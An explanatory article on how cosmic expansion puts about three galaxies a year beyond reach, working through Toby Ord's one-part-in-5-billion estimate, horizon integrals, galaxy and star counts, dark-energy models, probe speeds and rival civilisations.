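# How much of the reachable universe is lost for each year that expansion is delayed

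## Why does waiting put galaxies out of reach?

The expansion of space is speeding up, so galaxies keep passing beyond the farthest distance that anything leaving Earth could ever cross, even light with unlimited time to travel. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the rate at about three galaxies a year. Some 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and each year of delay in setting out reduces that total by about one part in 5 billion. Such figures matter to an old debate, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to start, over whether humanity should hurry into space or first make sure that it survives.

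### The expanding map

Astronomers discovered the expansion in the 1920s, when they found that most galaxies are receding from ours. A galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. An observer in any other galaxy would see the same pattern, because the space between all of them is stretching evenly. As Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, sets out, cosmologists can follow the stretching with a single number, the scale factor, which gives the size of cosmic distances at some time relative to today. Its present value is 1. When the universe was a billion years old it was about 0.15, so two galaxies that are now a billion light years apart were then 150 million light years apart. (A light year is the distance light travels in a year.)

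Expansion stretches all large distances by the same factor, so we can divide it out. Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor. On a map drawn in comoving distance, galaxies stay roughly in place and only the map's scale changes. The scale factor is 1 today, so a galaxy's comoving distance equals its actual distance today.

The gravity of matter slowed the expansion for roughly the first 7.5 billion years, and then the expansion began to accelerate. Astronomers discovered the acceleration in the late 1990s by observing exploding stars, and they call its cause dark energy. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, dark energy keeps the same density as space grows, while matter thins out. Dark energy already makes up about 69% of the energy in the universe, and its share is heading towards 100%. The expansion is therefore becoming exponential, with cosmic distances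 doubling every 12 billion years. Ord's figures assume ΛCDM and would change if dark energy were of a different kind.

### How far a signal can get

Light covers one light year of the space around it every year, always. On the comoving map, though, that light year counts for less and less. Once the scale factor reaches 2, a year of travel takes the light across only half a comoving light year. To find how far a signal sent at time *t* will ever get, one adds up these shrinking steps over all future time:

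$$r(t) = \int_t^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt'}{a(t')}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light and *a* is the scale factor. Whether the sum is finite depends on how fast *a* grows. If *a* grew in proportion to time, the steps would shrink so slowly that the sum would have no limit, and light could eventually get anywhere. If *a* grows exponentially, the sum is finite. If the exponential phase had already fully set in, a signal sent today would cover about 8.7 billion comoving light years in its first 12 billion years, then 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on, and the total would never pass 17.3 billion. The true limit is a little lower, about 16.5 billion light years, because the percentage rate of expansion is higher now than it will be later.

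Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin (2025), in *Cosmological horizons*, get almost the same number from newer measurements by the Planck satellite. They calculate that light that set out at the Big Bang could cover 63.69 billion light years in total and has covered 47.10 billion so far, which leaves 16.59 billion. Like Ord, they assume ΛCDM, so the agreement supports his arithmetic and inputs more than the model itself.

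Values from Ord's calculation show how the reach of a signal has fallen and will go on falling:

| Age of the universe | Scale factor | Comoving light years that light covers in a year | Farthest a signal sent then could ever get (billion light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 0.033 | 30 | 54.4 |
| 1 billion years | 0.15 | 6.7 | 43.6 |
| 13.8 billion years (today) | 1 | 1 | 16.5 |
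| 150 billion years | 2,754 | 0.00036 | 0.0063 |

Ord uses "affectable universe" for everything that a light signal leaving Earth now could ever reach, which is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Cosmologists call its boundary the event horizon and usually define it as the greatest distance from which an event happening now could ever become visible here. The two distances are always equal, since light takes as long to travel in as out. Spacecraft are slower than light, so they would not get as far.

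### Visible, receding, reachable

The affectable universe is much smaller than the observable universe, the region from which light or some other signal has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, and less than 5% of the galaxies in it are still within reach. Ord estimates that about 25 more galaxies come into view each year (strictly, the primordial gas that will form them), while about three pass out of reach.

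A galaxy is lost once nothing sent from here can ever reach it. Astronomers can still see it, because light that left it billions of years ago keeps arriving. The galaxies crossing the boundary now have a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that the expansion has stretched their light to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Telescopes routinely photograph galaxies with much higher redshifts. An astronomer who kept watching a lost galaxy would see it age ever more slowly and grow dimmer and redder, but would never see it past the moment it crossed. A signal only has to leave before the galaxy crosses, so one sent the year before will still arrive, after an enormous time.

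Galaxies are lost at an average rate of three a year, but those in a cluster are lost together. A cluster keeps its physical size as the universe expands, so it shrinks towards a point on the comoving map. The last signal that could reach it would take an almost unlimited time to arrive, and by then the cluster would be so small on the map that the signal would reach either all of it or none of it. Virgo, the nearest large cluster, has around 1,000 galaxies. Losing a cluster of that size is equivalent to more than three centuries of losses at the average rate.

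Some galaxies are within reach even though they are receding faster than light. Recession reaches the speed of light about 14.4 billion light years away, at the edge of what cosmologists call the Hubble volume, and the common claim that nothing beyond this distance is reachable is wrong. Under relativity, nothing can overtake a light beam, but there is no limit on how fast the space between two galaxies can grow. Davis and Lineweaver explain in *Expanding Confusion* how light can cross a gap that is growing faster than light. They discuss light travelling towards Earth, but the same reasoning applies to light travelling away from it.

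A galaxy 15 billion light years away recedes at about 1.04 times the speed of light, so the gap between it and a signal sent towards it today at first grows by about 0.04 light years a year. But the percentage rate of expansion is falling, so the distance at which galaxies recede at light speed is also growing, by a little under half a light year a year. After about 1.5 billion years that distance exceeds the gap, and the gap starts to shrink. For a galaxy more than 16.5 billion light years away, the gap grows too fast for this ever to happen.

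### What gravity keeps

Expansion separates galaxy clusters from one another, but it does not pull apart systems held together by their own gravity. The Milky Way belongs to one such system, the Local Group, which contains about 55 galaxies. These galaxies stay within reach no matter how long anyone waits.

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman treated the whole local supercluster, out to about 30 million light years, as the island that would remain. Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* (2003), later simulated about 84 billion years of evolution, starting from the observed layout of nearby galaxies. The Local Group is now falling towards Virgo, but it was unclear whether it would ever arrive. In the simulation, it moved towards Virgo in comoving coordinates for about 30 billion years, then stalled well short of it. Virgo goes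 out of reach roughly 88 billion years from now.

In the same year Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, derived a simple test. A body that now moves along with the expansion will stay bound to an object only if the object's mass *M*, in trillions of suns, satisfies

$$M > 3\left(\frac{r}{3.26}\right)^3$$

where *r* is the present distance in millions of light years. Virgo is about 52 million light years away, so it would need some 12,000 trillion suns to keep the Milky Way. It has between 50 and 100 trillion. Inside the Local Group the margin runs the other way. A region needs a density about 19 times the cosmic average to hold together, and on the figures that Nagamine and Loeb use, the space that the Milky Way and Andromeda share has about 265 times the average.

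Astronomers are less sure whether the Milky Way and Andromeda will merge. An earlier study put the chance at about 50% within 10 billion years. *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System* (2026) raises it to 90% in its main model, with a range of 65% to 100% depending on Andromeda's sideways motion. In *The Influence of Hubble Expansion on the Future Merger*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 108 simulations with and without cosmic expansion. Expansion made almost no difference when Andromeda's sideways speed was low. Above 66.5 kilometres per second, it noticeably delayed the merger and in some runs prevented it, though Zhou and colleagues warn that treating the two galaxies as an isolated pair is unreliable at those speeds. The measurement they use implies a sideways speed of about 36 kilometres per second. Even without a merger, Andromeda would stay within reach if the two galaxies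 kept orbiting each other.

Everything outside the Local Group eventually goes out of reach. Ord dates this to a cosmic age of about 150 billion years, when a new signal could cross only 6.3 million comoving light years, too little to get to the next group. Other published dates run from about 100 to 175 billion years, mostly because the calculations count different things. Nagamine and Loeb's figure of 100 billion is roughly when Virgo goes out of reach, and smaller groups nearby follow later. Busha and colleagues get 175 billion for the Local Group by calculating when expansion will have carried the edge of its gravitational influence to their horizon. They put that edge only about 3 million light years out today and the horizon 41 billion light years away, whereas Ord's horizon settles at 17.3 billion. Each of those two choices adds somewhat more than ten billion years, so using Ord's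 distances instead would bring their date close to his.

### From seeing to reaching

Most of this early work was about astronomy. Krauss and Starkman noted that a signal sent today will never reach objects beyond the horizon, which they put at about 18 billion light years, but they were concerned with how much a civilisation could keep learning, and how much energy it could collect, as other galaxies receded. Loeb's *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy* dealt with the latest point in a distant source's life that could ever be seen from here. A review of the field soon afterwards, *Issues on the cosmological constant*, stated that galaxies beyond redshift 1.8 cannot be reached even in principle, but gave this only one sentence. It then joked about the urgency of finishing extragalactic astronomy within 100 billion years.

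In *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (2005), Jeremy Heyl calculated how far a rocket could travel if it accelerated constantly at one Earth gravity. The expansion acts on the rocket like friction, capping its speed relative to the galaxies it passes at a value extremely close to the speed of light. He found that the rocket could approach galaxies at redshift 1.7 on a one-way trip, or 0.65 if the crew meant to come home. His one-way figure differs from 1.8 because he used a slightly different value for the density of matter. Reaching these limits would take forever, but getting 99% of the way would take about a century of ship's time, because clocks on so fast a ship run slow. During the round trip, 72 billion years would pass in the Milky Way.

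Ord objects that the older literature's standard definition of the event horizon is about what observers who stay in one place can see. He finds it hard to see why anyone should care whether an event in a galaxy billions of light years away is happening now or happened a million years ago, but easy to see why they should care which galaxies a journey starting now could reach. As far as he knew, the reachable region had no official name, so he proposed one. Heyl had asked how far a ship could get, and Ord also asked how much less it could reach if it left later, a loss that can be measured in galaxies per year.

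## How is the yearly loss calculated?

Suppose a signal leaves next year instead of today. The distance it can ever cover is the same sum of shrinking yearly steps as before, but without the first step. All the later steps stay as they were. The scale factor today is 1, so the missing step is one comoving light year long. The radius of the affectable universe therefore shrinks by one light year out of 16.5 billion. In general,

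$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{c}{a(t)}$$

The volume of a sphere goes as the cube of its radius, so a tiny percentage cut in the radius takes three times that percentage off the volume:

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3\,\Delta r}{r} = \frac{3}{16.5\text{ billion}} = \frac{1}{5.5\text{ billion}}$$

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which overstates the loss by about a tenth. He had already given the rounded figure in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future. Treating a share of volume as a share of galaxies assumes that galaxies are spread evenly through space. Nearby galaxies are unevenly spread, but cosmologists treat the distribution as roughly even over distances above 300 million light years, and this sphere's radius is 55 times that.

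### Where 16.5 billion comes from

The radius is the only measured quantity in that calculation, and Ord works it out from five inputs. One is the present rate of expansion, *H*₀, at which distances grow by one part in 14.4 billion a year. The others are the fractions of the universe's energy in matter (0.308), dark energy (0.692) and radiation (0.000098), and the curvature of space, which is zero.

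No simple formula gives the scale factor at a chosen time. The reverse is easier, since one can calculate the time at which the universe reaches a chosen scale factor:

$$t(a) = \frac{1}{H_0}\int_0^a \frac{da'}{\sqrt{\Omega_R a'^{-2} + \Omega_M a'^{-1} + \Omega_K + \Omega_\Lambda a'^{2}}}$$

The four Ω terms represent radiation, matter, curvature and dark energy. Ord does the sum in a spreadsheet. The scale factor starts at one millionth in the first row and grows by about half a percent per row until it reaches one million, after about 6,000 rows. Each row gives the age of the universe at that point and how far light could have travelled since the Big Bang. That distance is 46.4 billion light years in today's row and levels off at 62.9 billion in the last rows. The difference, 16.5 billion light years, is how far light can still travel.

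A shorter route confirms the number. If we leave out radiation, which hardly matters from now on, and write *u* for 1/*a*, the remaining distance becomes

$$r = \frac{c}{H_0}\int_0^1 \frac{du}{\sqrt{\Omega_\Lambda + \Omega_M u^3}}$$

The integrand is 1.20 at one end of the range and 1 at the other, so the answer must lie between 14.4 and 17.3 billion light years. The integrand's average is about 1.146, which gives 14.4 × 1.146 = 16.5 billion light years.

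### Counting the galaxies

The number of galaxies lost is much less certain than the share. A shell one light year thick at the edge of the affectable universe has a volume of about 3,400 cubic mega-light-years (a mega-light-year is a million light years). Astronomers usually count galaxies per cubic megaparsec, which is about 35 cubic mega-light-years, so the shell's volume is almost exactly 100 cubic megaparsecs. The number of galaxies lost each year is therefore about 100 times the assumed number per cubic megaparsec.

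Ord takes his galaxy density from *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8 and its Implications* (Conselice, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016), which combines many surveys and fits a formula for how the number of galaxies in a fixed comoving volume has fallen over time. For today's universe, the formula gives 0.032 galaxies per cubic megaparsec, or 0.0009 per cubic mega-light-year. At that density, the yearly loss is about three galaxies.

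Ord's headline numbers give a different answer because they are rounded. His calculation gave 17.5 billion reachable galaxies, and dividing that by 5.5 billion gives 3.2. He rounded the 17.5 billion up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty, and dividing 20 billion by 5.5 billion gives 3.6, or 4 with his rounded 5 billion.

The number of galaxies lost each year is uncertain, though. Conselice and colleagues count every galaxy whose stars have a total mass of at least a million suns, because most smaller objects nearby are star clusters or debris from collisions between galaxies. But few of their surveys could detect galaxies that faint. Even the nearest surveys were mostly complete only down to about 100 million suns, so the researchers extended their fitted curves below the data, and they warn that the total depends strongly on the minimum mass chosen. The error they quote on the slope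 of their formula would alone allow a loss of two to five galaxies a year.

A newer count includes much fainter galaxies. Measuring a galaxy's distance accurately requires a spectrum, and most dwarf galaxies are too dim for that. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *PAC in DESI. I. Galaxy Stellar Mass Function into the 10^6M☉ Frontier*, therefore estimated the number of dwarfs statistically. They took bright galaxies whose distances the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona had measured, and counted the faint objects around them in deeper photographs. Any surplus over the background should lie at about the same distance as the bright galaxy. They found far more dwarfs than earlier surveys had, probably because those surveys could see dwarfs only near the Milky Way and that region is unusually empty.

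The densities that Xu and colleagues list add up to about 2.5 galaxies per cubic megaparsec for galaxies more massive than a million suns, which is about 80 times Conselice's figure. For galaxies more massive than 100 million suns, the total is only 0.04 per cubic megaparsec.

| Source of the density | Galaxies per cubic megaparsec | Galaxies within reach | Lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough conventional value | 0.01 | 5 billion | 1 |
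| Conselice and colleagues, above 1 million suns | 0.032 | 17.5 billion | 3 |
| Xu and colleagues, above 100 million suns | 0.04 | 21 billion | 4 |
| Xu and colleagues, above 1 million suns | 2.5 | 1.4 trillion | 250 |

The figure of 250 is much less certain than the figure of 4. Xu and colleagues could compare their results with another deep survey only down to about 40 million suns. Below that, the count consists mostly of red dwarf galaxies, and their estimated number depends on an assumption about how they cluster. Current models of galaxy formation also do not reproduce such a steep rise. However, the sample of red galaxies is incomplete at the very bottom of the range, which would make the true number even higher.

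The density of galaxies doesn't affect the share lost each year, because it scales the number of galaxies in the shell and in the whole sphere equally and so cancels when one is divided by the other. All four rows of the table therefore imply a yearly loss of one part in 5.5 billion. Ord expected that astronomers might find many more small, faint galaxies, and noted in a footnote that this would also make the average galaxy less impressive.

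### Counting the stars

In an appendix to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) argues that the density of stars is a more natural measure than the density of galaxies, because it depends less on an arbitrary decision about what counts as a galaxy. The paper models how far self-replicating machines could have spread between galaxies by now, and for convenience it uses the rough galaxy density in the first row of the table.

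Most stars are in large galaxies. Li and White, in *The distribution of stellar mass in the low-redshift Universe* (2009), calculated that 60% of all stars are in galaxies within a factor of 2.75 of half the Milky Way's stellar mass. The new dwarf galaxies add little to the total stellar mass. By Xu and colleagues' densities, galaxies between one million and 100 million solar masses make up more than 98% of all galaxies, but their combined mass is only about 5% of the total stellar mass that Driver and colleagues measured in *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2022).

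Kipping divides the measured mass of stars per cubic megaparsec by an average of half a solar mass per star, and gets about a billion stars. The shell lost each year then holds about 100 billion stars, so about 3,000 go out of reach every second. The lower stellar mass in *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* would reduce that rate to about 1,900.

Ord writes of "thousands of stars every second", which fits. But he also estimates that the affectable universe contains 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, which implies a loss of 6,000 to 600,000 a second. The upper end is hard to believe because 10²³ stars spread over 20 billion galaxies would average 5 trillion per galaxy, and Andromeda, the largest galaxy in the Local Group, has about one trillion. Kipping's density implies about 5 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, half the low end of Ord's range.

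Popular accounts differ by a similar margin. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* puts the loss at 160 billion stars a year, enough for one major galaxy. This is about 5,000 stars a second, which agrees reasonably well with Kipping and Ord. Ord gives three galaxies a year instead of one because the average galaxy in his count is much smaller than a "major" one.

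The animation channel Kurzgesagt arrived at a far higher figure, 60,000 stars a second, for its video *The Final Border Humanity Will Never Cross* (2021), which says that around 22 million stars have gone out of reach since the viewer started watching. The calculation assumes 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, the top of a range that begins at 10²², which gives a density about 80 times Kipping's. It puts the horizon at 18 billion light years, a figure from Krauss and Starkman's paper of 2000, which makes the shell about a fifth larger in area. It also counts only 0.21 light years of each year's shell as lost, when the whole light year is, which lowers the result. The final figure is about 20 times too high, and nearly all of the excess comes from the star count.

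### Longer delays

For a delay of a few million years, the loss is roughly the yearly share multiplied by the number of years. For long delays, this method overstates the loss (it gives 180% for 10 billion years), because each year's loss is a share of a smaller remainder. Ord gives rounded values for a range of delays. The table compares them with unrounded values calculated from the same cosmological inputs and with a simple approximation.

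| Delay | Share lost, Ord's rounding | Share lost, unrounded | Share lost, exponential approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.018% | 0.018% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 16.6% | 16.2% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 83.0% | 82.9% |

The approximation is

$$\text{share left after } T \text{ years} = e^{-3T/17\text{ billion}}$$

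The calculation works because, in proper distance, which includes the expansion of space, galaxies at the edge of the affectable universe recede at about 1.15 light years a year, while the edge moves outwards at only about 0.15. Galaxies therefore pass beyond the edge at a rate of one light year a year. The proper radius is growing from 16.5 billion light years today towards a final 17.3 billion, even as the comoving radius, which factors out expansion, shrinks towards zero.

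The share lost in any year is 3 divided by this ordinary radius in light-years. It is one part in 5.5 billion now and will settle at one part in 5.8 billion. Because this share is nearly constant, the amount within reach decays almost exponentially, and the calculation can use a radius of 17 billion light-years, a convenient value between the present and final radii. Half of what is now within reach will be gone after just under 4 billion years.

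The number of galaxies lost each year falls because the percentage lost stays almost the same while fewer galaxies remain reachable. At Ord's galaxy density, the loss will drop from three galaxies a year to about one every two years over the next 10 billion years.

Ord also lists a loss of 99.9999997% for a delay of 150 billion years. For this figure, he counts the 55 galaxies of the Local Group as all that remains of the 20 billion now within reach. The exponential formula would instead leave less than a tenth of one galaxy, because it omits the gravity that holds the Local Group together.

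## What could make the loss larger or smaller?

In any dark energy model with a horizon, the reachable radius shrinks by one light year this year, because the scale factor is defined as 1 today. The models differ only in how large that radius is, and a smaller radius means a larger share is lost. For the yearly loss to reach one part in a billion, the radius would have to be 3 billion light years, less than a fifth of the standard figure.

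### Other kinds of dark energy

Cosmologists sort the possibilities by a number, *w*, which is the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Ordinary matter has a *w* of 0, and the constant dark energy of ΛCDM has a *w* of −1. Ord put the measured value within about 10% of −1. If *w* stays fixed over time, the reachable radius is

$$r = \frac{c}{H_0}\int_0^1 \frac{du}{\sqrt{\Omega_M u^3 + \Omega_\Lambda u^{3(1+w)}}}$$

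which reduces to the earlier formula when *w* is −1.

If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, dark energy thins out as space grows, but slowly enough that the expansion keeps accelerating. Only a finite number of galaxies can then ever be reached, much as in ΛCDM. If *w* is above −1/3, the expansion eventually slows down and light can reach any galaxy given enough time, so no galaxy goes out of reach for good. *An Introduction into the Theory of Cosmological Structure Formation* (2012) gives the same dividing line and notes that there is no horizon at exactly −1/3 either.

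If *w* is below −1, dark energy becomes denser as space expands. The scale factor would reach infinity in a finite time, and the expansion would tear apart galaxy clusters and groups, including the Local Group, then galaxies and finally atoms. Cosmologists call this the Big Rip. If *w* were −1.1, it would happen in about 115 billion years.

The table applies the formula with Ord's values for the other inputs.

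| *w*, held constant | Radius within reach (billion light years) | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3 | 1 part in 1 billion |
| −1.1 | 14.3 | 1 part in 4.8 billion |
| −1 (ΛCDM) | 16.5 | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| −0.9 | 19.4 | 1 part in 6.5 billion |
| −0.8 | 23.7 | 1 part in 7.9 billion |
| −1/3 or above | no limit | none |

A 10% error in *w* therefore changes the yearly loss by less than a fifth. No measurement comes anywhere near −4.

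### Is dark energy weakening?

The bigger uncertainty is whether *w* changes. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (March 2025) reported hints of such a change in the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument's map of the past 11 billion years. Most analyses describe *w* as changing linearly with the scale factor *a*, using *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), where *w*₀ is today's value and *w*ₐ sets how fast *w* changes as *a* grows.

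The strength of the hint depended on which catalogue of exploding stars researchers combined with the map and measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists 2.8, 3.8 and 4.2 sigma for the three main catalogues. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3-sigma discrepancy about once in 370 tries and a 4.2-sigma one about once in 37,000. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before they announce a discovery.

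The 4.2 sigma preference for evolving dark energy fell to 3.2 sigma, or odds of about 5 to 1, after the recalibration in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025). *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) attributes the earlier preference to the old calibration, and finds roughly even odds on the recalibrated data, slightly favouring a cosmological constant. These odds depend on how wide a range of *w*₀ and *w*ₐ an analyst allows beforehand, so analyses of much the same data can give different odds.

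Calibration probably doesn't explain the whole signal, though. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) used the full six years of the Dark Energy Survey, which also measured how galaxies cluster and how gravity bends their light. They got 3.0 sigma when they combined this with the other data, and still got 2.6 when they left out the supernovae. Camilleri and colleagues merged two of the catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae and got 3.3 sigma, though only a weak preference by Bayesian odds. In *Study of dynamical dark energy*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried five formulas for *w* and got between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma.

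A team at Yonsei University in Seoul claimed in 2025 that the expansion was not accelerating at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) also reports that the acceleration continues.

The yearly loss depends on how *w* changes in the future. Camilleri and colleagues' best fit has *w*₀ at −0.861 and *w*ₐ at −0.60. If *w* stopped changing today and stayed at −0.861, the reachable radius would be about 21 billion light years and the loss one part in 7 billion. If *w* instead followed the fit's straight line, it would keep rising. The expansion would stop accelerating in about 10 billion years, when cosmic distances were 1.8 times what they are now, and dark energy would then fade away. There would be no horizon, so the yearly loss would be zero, although delay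 would still make every arrival later.

Other work has reached the same result. In *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026), which takes DESI's numbers at face value, matter comes to dominate the universe again. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) describes a fading form of dark energy that fits the data and makes the horizon integral diverge. But the straight line is only a convenient summary of how *w* has behaved so far, and no observation tests it at scale factors above 1, the only range that matters here.

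In some models, the universe eventually collapses. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) found a 93.8% preference, within one model, for a future transition to negative energy density, which may make the universe collapse. In the best fit from *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), the collapse is about 20 billion years away, but that work started from the 4.2-sigma result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a remote possibility.

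Even then, if dark energy only weakens, the loss per year of delay would be at most one part in 3.6 billion. The percentage rate of expansion would never again exceed today's, so light would cover at least 10.8 billion comoving light years in 20 billion years. A galaxy reached just before the end would be of little use, however, so the share of useful galaxies lost each year would be somewhat higher.

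### Slower ships

The figures so far assume ships that travel at light speed. Ord points out that a ship which keeps up a constant fraction of light speed can reach that same fraction of the distance. At 10% of light speed, the radius is a tenth as large and the number of galaxies within it is a thousandth as large. But a year's delay also shrinks the radius by only a tenth of a light year, so the share of galaxies lost is still one part in 5.5 billion. This scaling holds down to about 2% of light speed. Below that, a ship could not get far enough for the unevenness of nearby space to average out, and below about 0.2% it could not escape the Milky Way.

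The expansion of the universe slows anything that coasts, so a probe needs engines or frequent stops to relaunch if it is to keep a constant speed. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), counted the galaxies that coasting probes could reach. The table compares their counts with the number reachable at constant speed, using Ord's galaxy density.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reachable at constant speed | Armstrong and Sandberg's count | Yearly loss for coasting probes |
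|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 billion | 116 million | 1 part in 6.0 billion |
| 80% | 9.0 billion | 762 million | 1 part in 5.9 billion |
| 99% | 17 billion | 4.13 billion | 1 part in 5.6 billion |

Part of the gap between the two counts comes from the assumed density of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply about 0.012 galaxies per cubic megaparsec, a little over a third of Ord's value. The rest comes from coasting, which roughly halves the reach of a slow probe but hardly affects one launched at 99% of light speed. The values in the last column, calculated from Ord's cosmological inputs, barely change.

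The total depends heavily on speed, so a small increase in ship speed can make up for a delay. Waiting a year shrinks the reachable radius by one part in 16.5 billion, and since the radius is proportional to speed, a speed gain of one part in 16.5 billion restores it. Ord writes that a year's wait would be worth it if it improved speeds by one part in 5 billion, which is about three times the gain needed. For a ship at half the speed of light, the gain needed is 9 millimetres per second for a year's delay and about 9 kilometres per second for a million years. A billion years would need an increase from 50% to about 53% of light speed.

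### Fuel burned while waiting

Other natural processes besides the expansion of space also use up the universe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, proposed a limit on the total loss from all these processes, including expansion. The universe is more than 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if they were destroying more than about one part in 10 billion of its accessible value each year, because anything much faster should already have destroyed nearly all of it. EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Astronomical waste*, adds that the observed rates of cosmic expansion and of stars burning down seem slow enough to fit this limit.

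This fails as a strict ceiling because Ord's loss is nearly twice as large, but it does much better as a rough guide. The reachable radius has shrunk from 62.9 to 16.5 billion light years since the Big Bang. That leaves 1.8% of the original volume, an average loss of one part in 3.4 billion a year.

The rule also works better now than it will later. When the universe was a billion years old, the rule's upper limit on the yearly loss was one part in a billion, and the actual loss was one part in 2.2 billion. When the universe is 100 billion years old, the limit will be one part in 100 billion, but the actual loss will have settled well above that, at one part in 5.8 billion. A rule based on age also can't rule out a process that began only recently, as dark energy's dominance did.

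If starlight were the only usable energy, the burning of stars would add roughly a fifth to the loss from expansion. Ord estimates that the stars in the affectable universe give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and that starlight will carry away less than 0.001% of the total mass of matter. On those figures, one year of starlight is about one part in 25 billion of all the starlight there will ever be, or slightly more, since 0.001% is an upper limit.

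It may add far less, because starlight is only a small part of the energy in matter. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass over their lifetimes. Matter falling into a black hole through the hot disc around it gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, at least 57 times as much. A civilisation that could collect this energy would lose only about one part in 1.4 trillion of the stars' usable energy for each year their light went unused. Ord says the engineering obstacles are considerable, and nobody knows how much matter a civilisation could harness.

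One proposal is to leave most of the energy unused for a very long time. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that is proportional to temperature. The background radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. In about 500 billion years it will be a trillion times colder, so the same energy could in principle erase a trillion times as many bits. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that advanced civilisations might be lying dormant until then.

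Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain. A computer has to get rid of the disorder it produces, but it can transfer that disorder to matter instead of to the background radiation. The universe is full of matter that is far from maximum disorder and could absorb it, bit for bit, at any temperature. If they are right, a computation would use no more resources now than later. Even if they are wrong, a civilisation that planned to wait would have no reason to set out late, because it would first have to collect its matter before cosmic expansion carried it away.

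### Rivals

All these figures assume that no one else wants the galaxies. Ord expects that in a universe with no horizon, an expanding civilisation would eventually meet others on every side, however rare they are. This could also happen in our universe.

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, modelled two civilisations that spread at the same speed and keep whatever they reach first. The later one sets out just as it sees the earlier one beginning to expand. What it sees is old news, though, because its rival has been spreading for as long as the light took to arrive. The volume left for the latecomer is

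$$V = \frac{\pi (C-A)\left[3r^2(C+A) - (C-A)^2(C+A) + 2r^3\right]}{3C}$$

where 2*C* is the distance between the two starting points, 2*A* is the rival's radius when the latecomer sets out, and *r* is how far the latecomer could get unopposed.

A further year of delay shrinks *r* by a year's travel and increases *A* by half of that. For a rival 3 billion light years away, the formula gives these results:

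| Speed of both (share of light speed) | Share of its unopposed volume the latecomer gets | Yearly loss from further delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 1 part in 3.7 billion |
| 50% | 35% | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| 90% | 6% | 1 part in 320 million |
| 99% | 0.6% | 1 part in 30 million |

At 99% of light speed, delay loses more than 180 times as much of the reachable universe as it would without a rival, because the rival arrives soon after its own light. Above around three quarters of light speed, faster ships no longer help the latecomer, since its rival has them too. With two such rivals a quarter of the sky apart, Olson found that a latecomer expanding faster than 76% of light speed would eventually be hemmed in on every side.

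Astronomers have not seen any such civilisation, but this is only weak evidence that none exist. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, ran 81 scenarios with expansion speeds from 10% to 90% of light speed. In nearly all of them, an observer would have to look out to at least 250 million light years to expect to see one. In every scenario with expansion at 90% of light speed, the expected number visible was below one, no matter how far the observer looked.

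*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021), the "grabby aliens" paper, estimates that expanding civilisations already hold 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity seems to have appeared strangely early, because many stars will last far longer than the Sun and so most advanced life should appear long after today. The paper's explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers to evolve. Its estimates come from a model fitted to the date of humanity's appearance, the number of difficult steps in the history of life on Earth, and the lack of visible aliens.

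Even 30 million galaxies is only 0.15% of Ord's 20 billion. At his galaxy density, domains of these sizes would have radii of roughly 0.3 to 2 billion light years. When two fronts approach each other at the same speed, starting one of them a year late moves their meeting point back by half the distance it travels in a year, or more if they meet at an angle. If everyone expands at half the speed of light, the yearly loss is at least one part in 2.7 billion for the largest domains and at least one part in 400 million for the smallest. These losses are about 2 to 14 times the figure for an empty universe.

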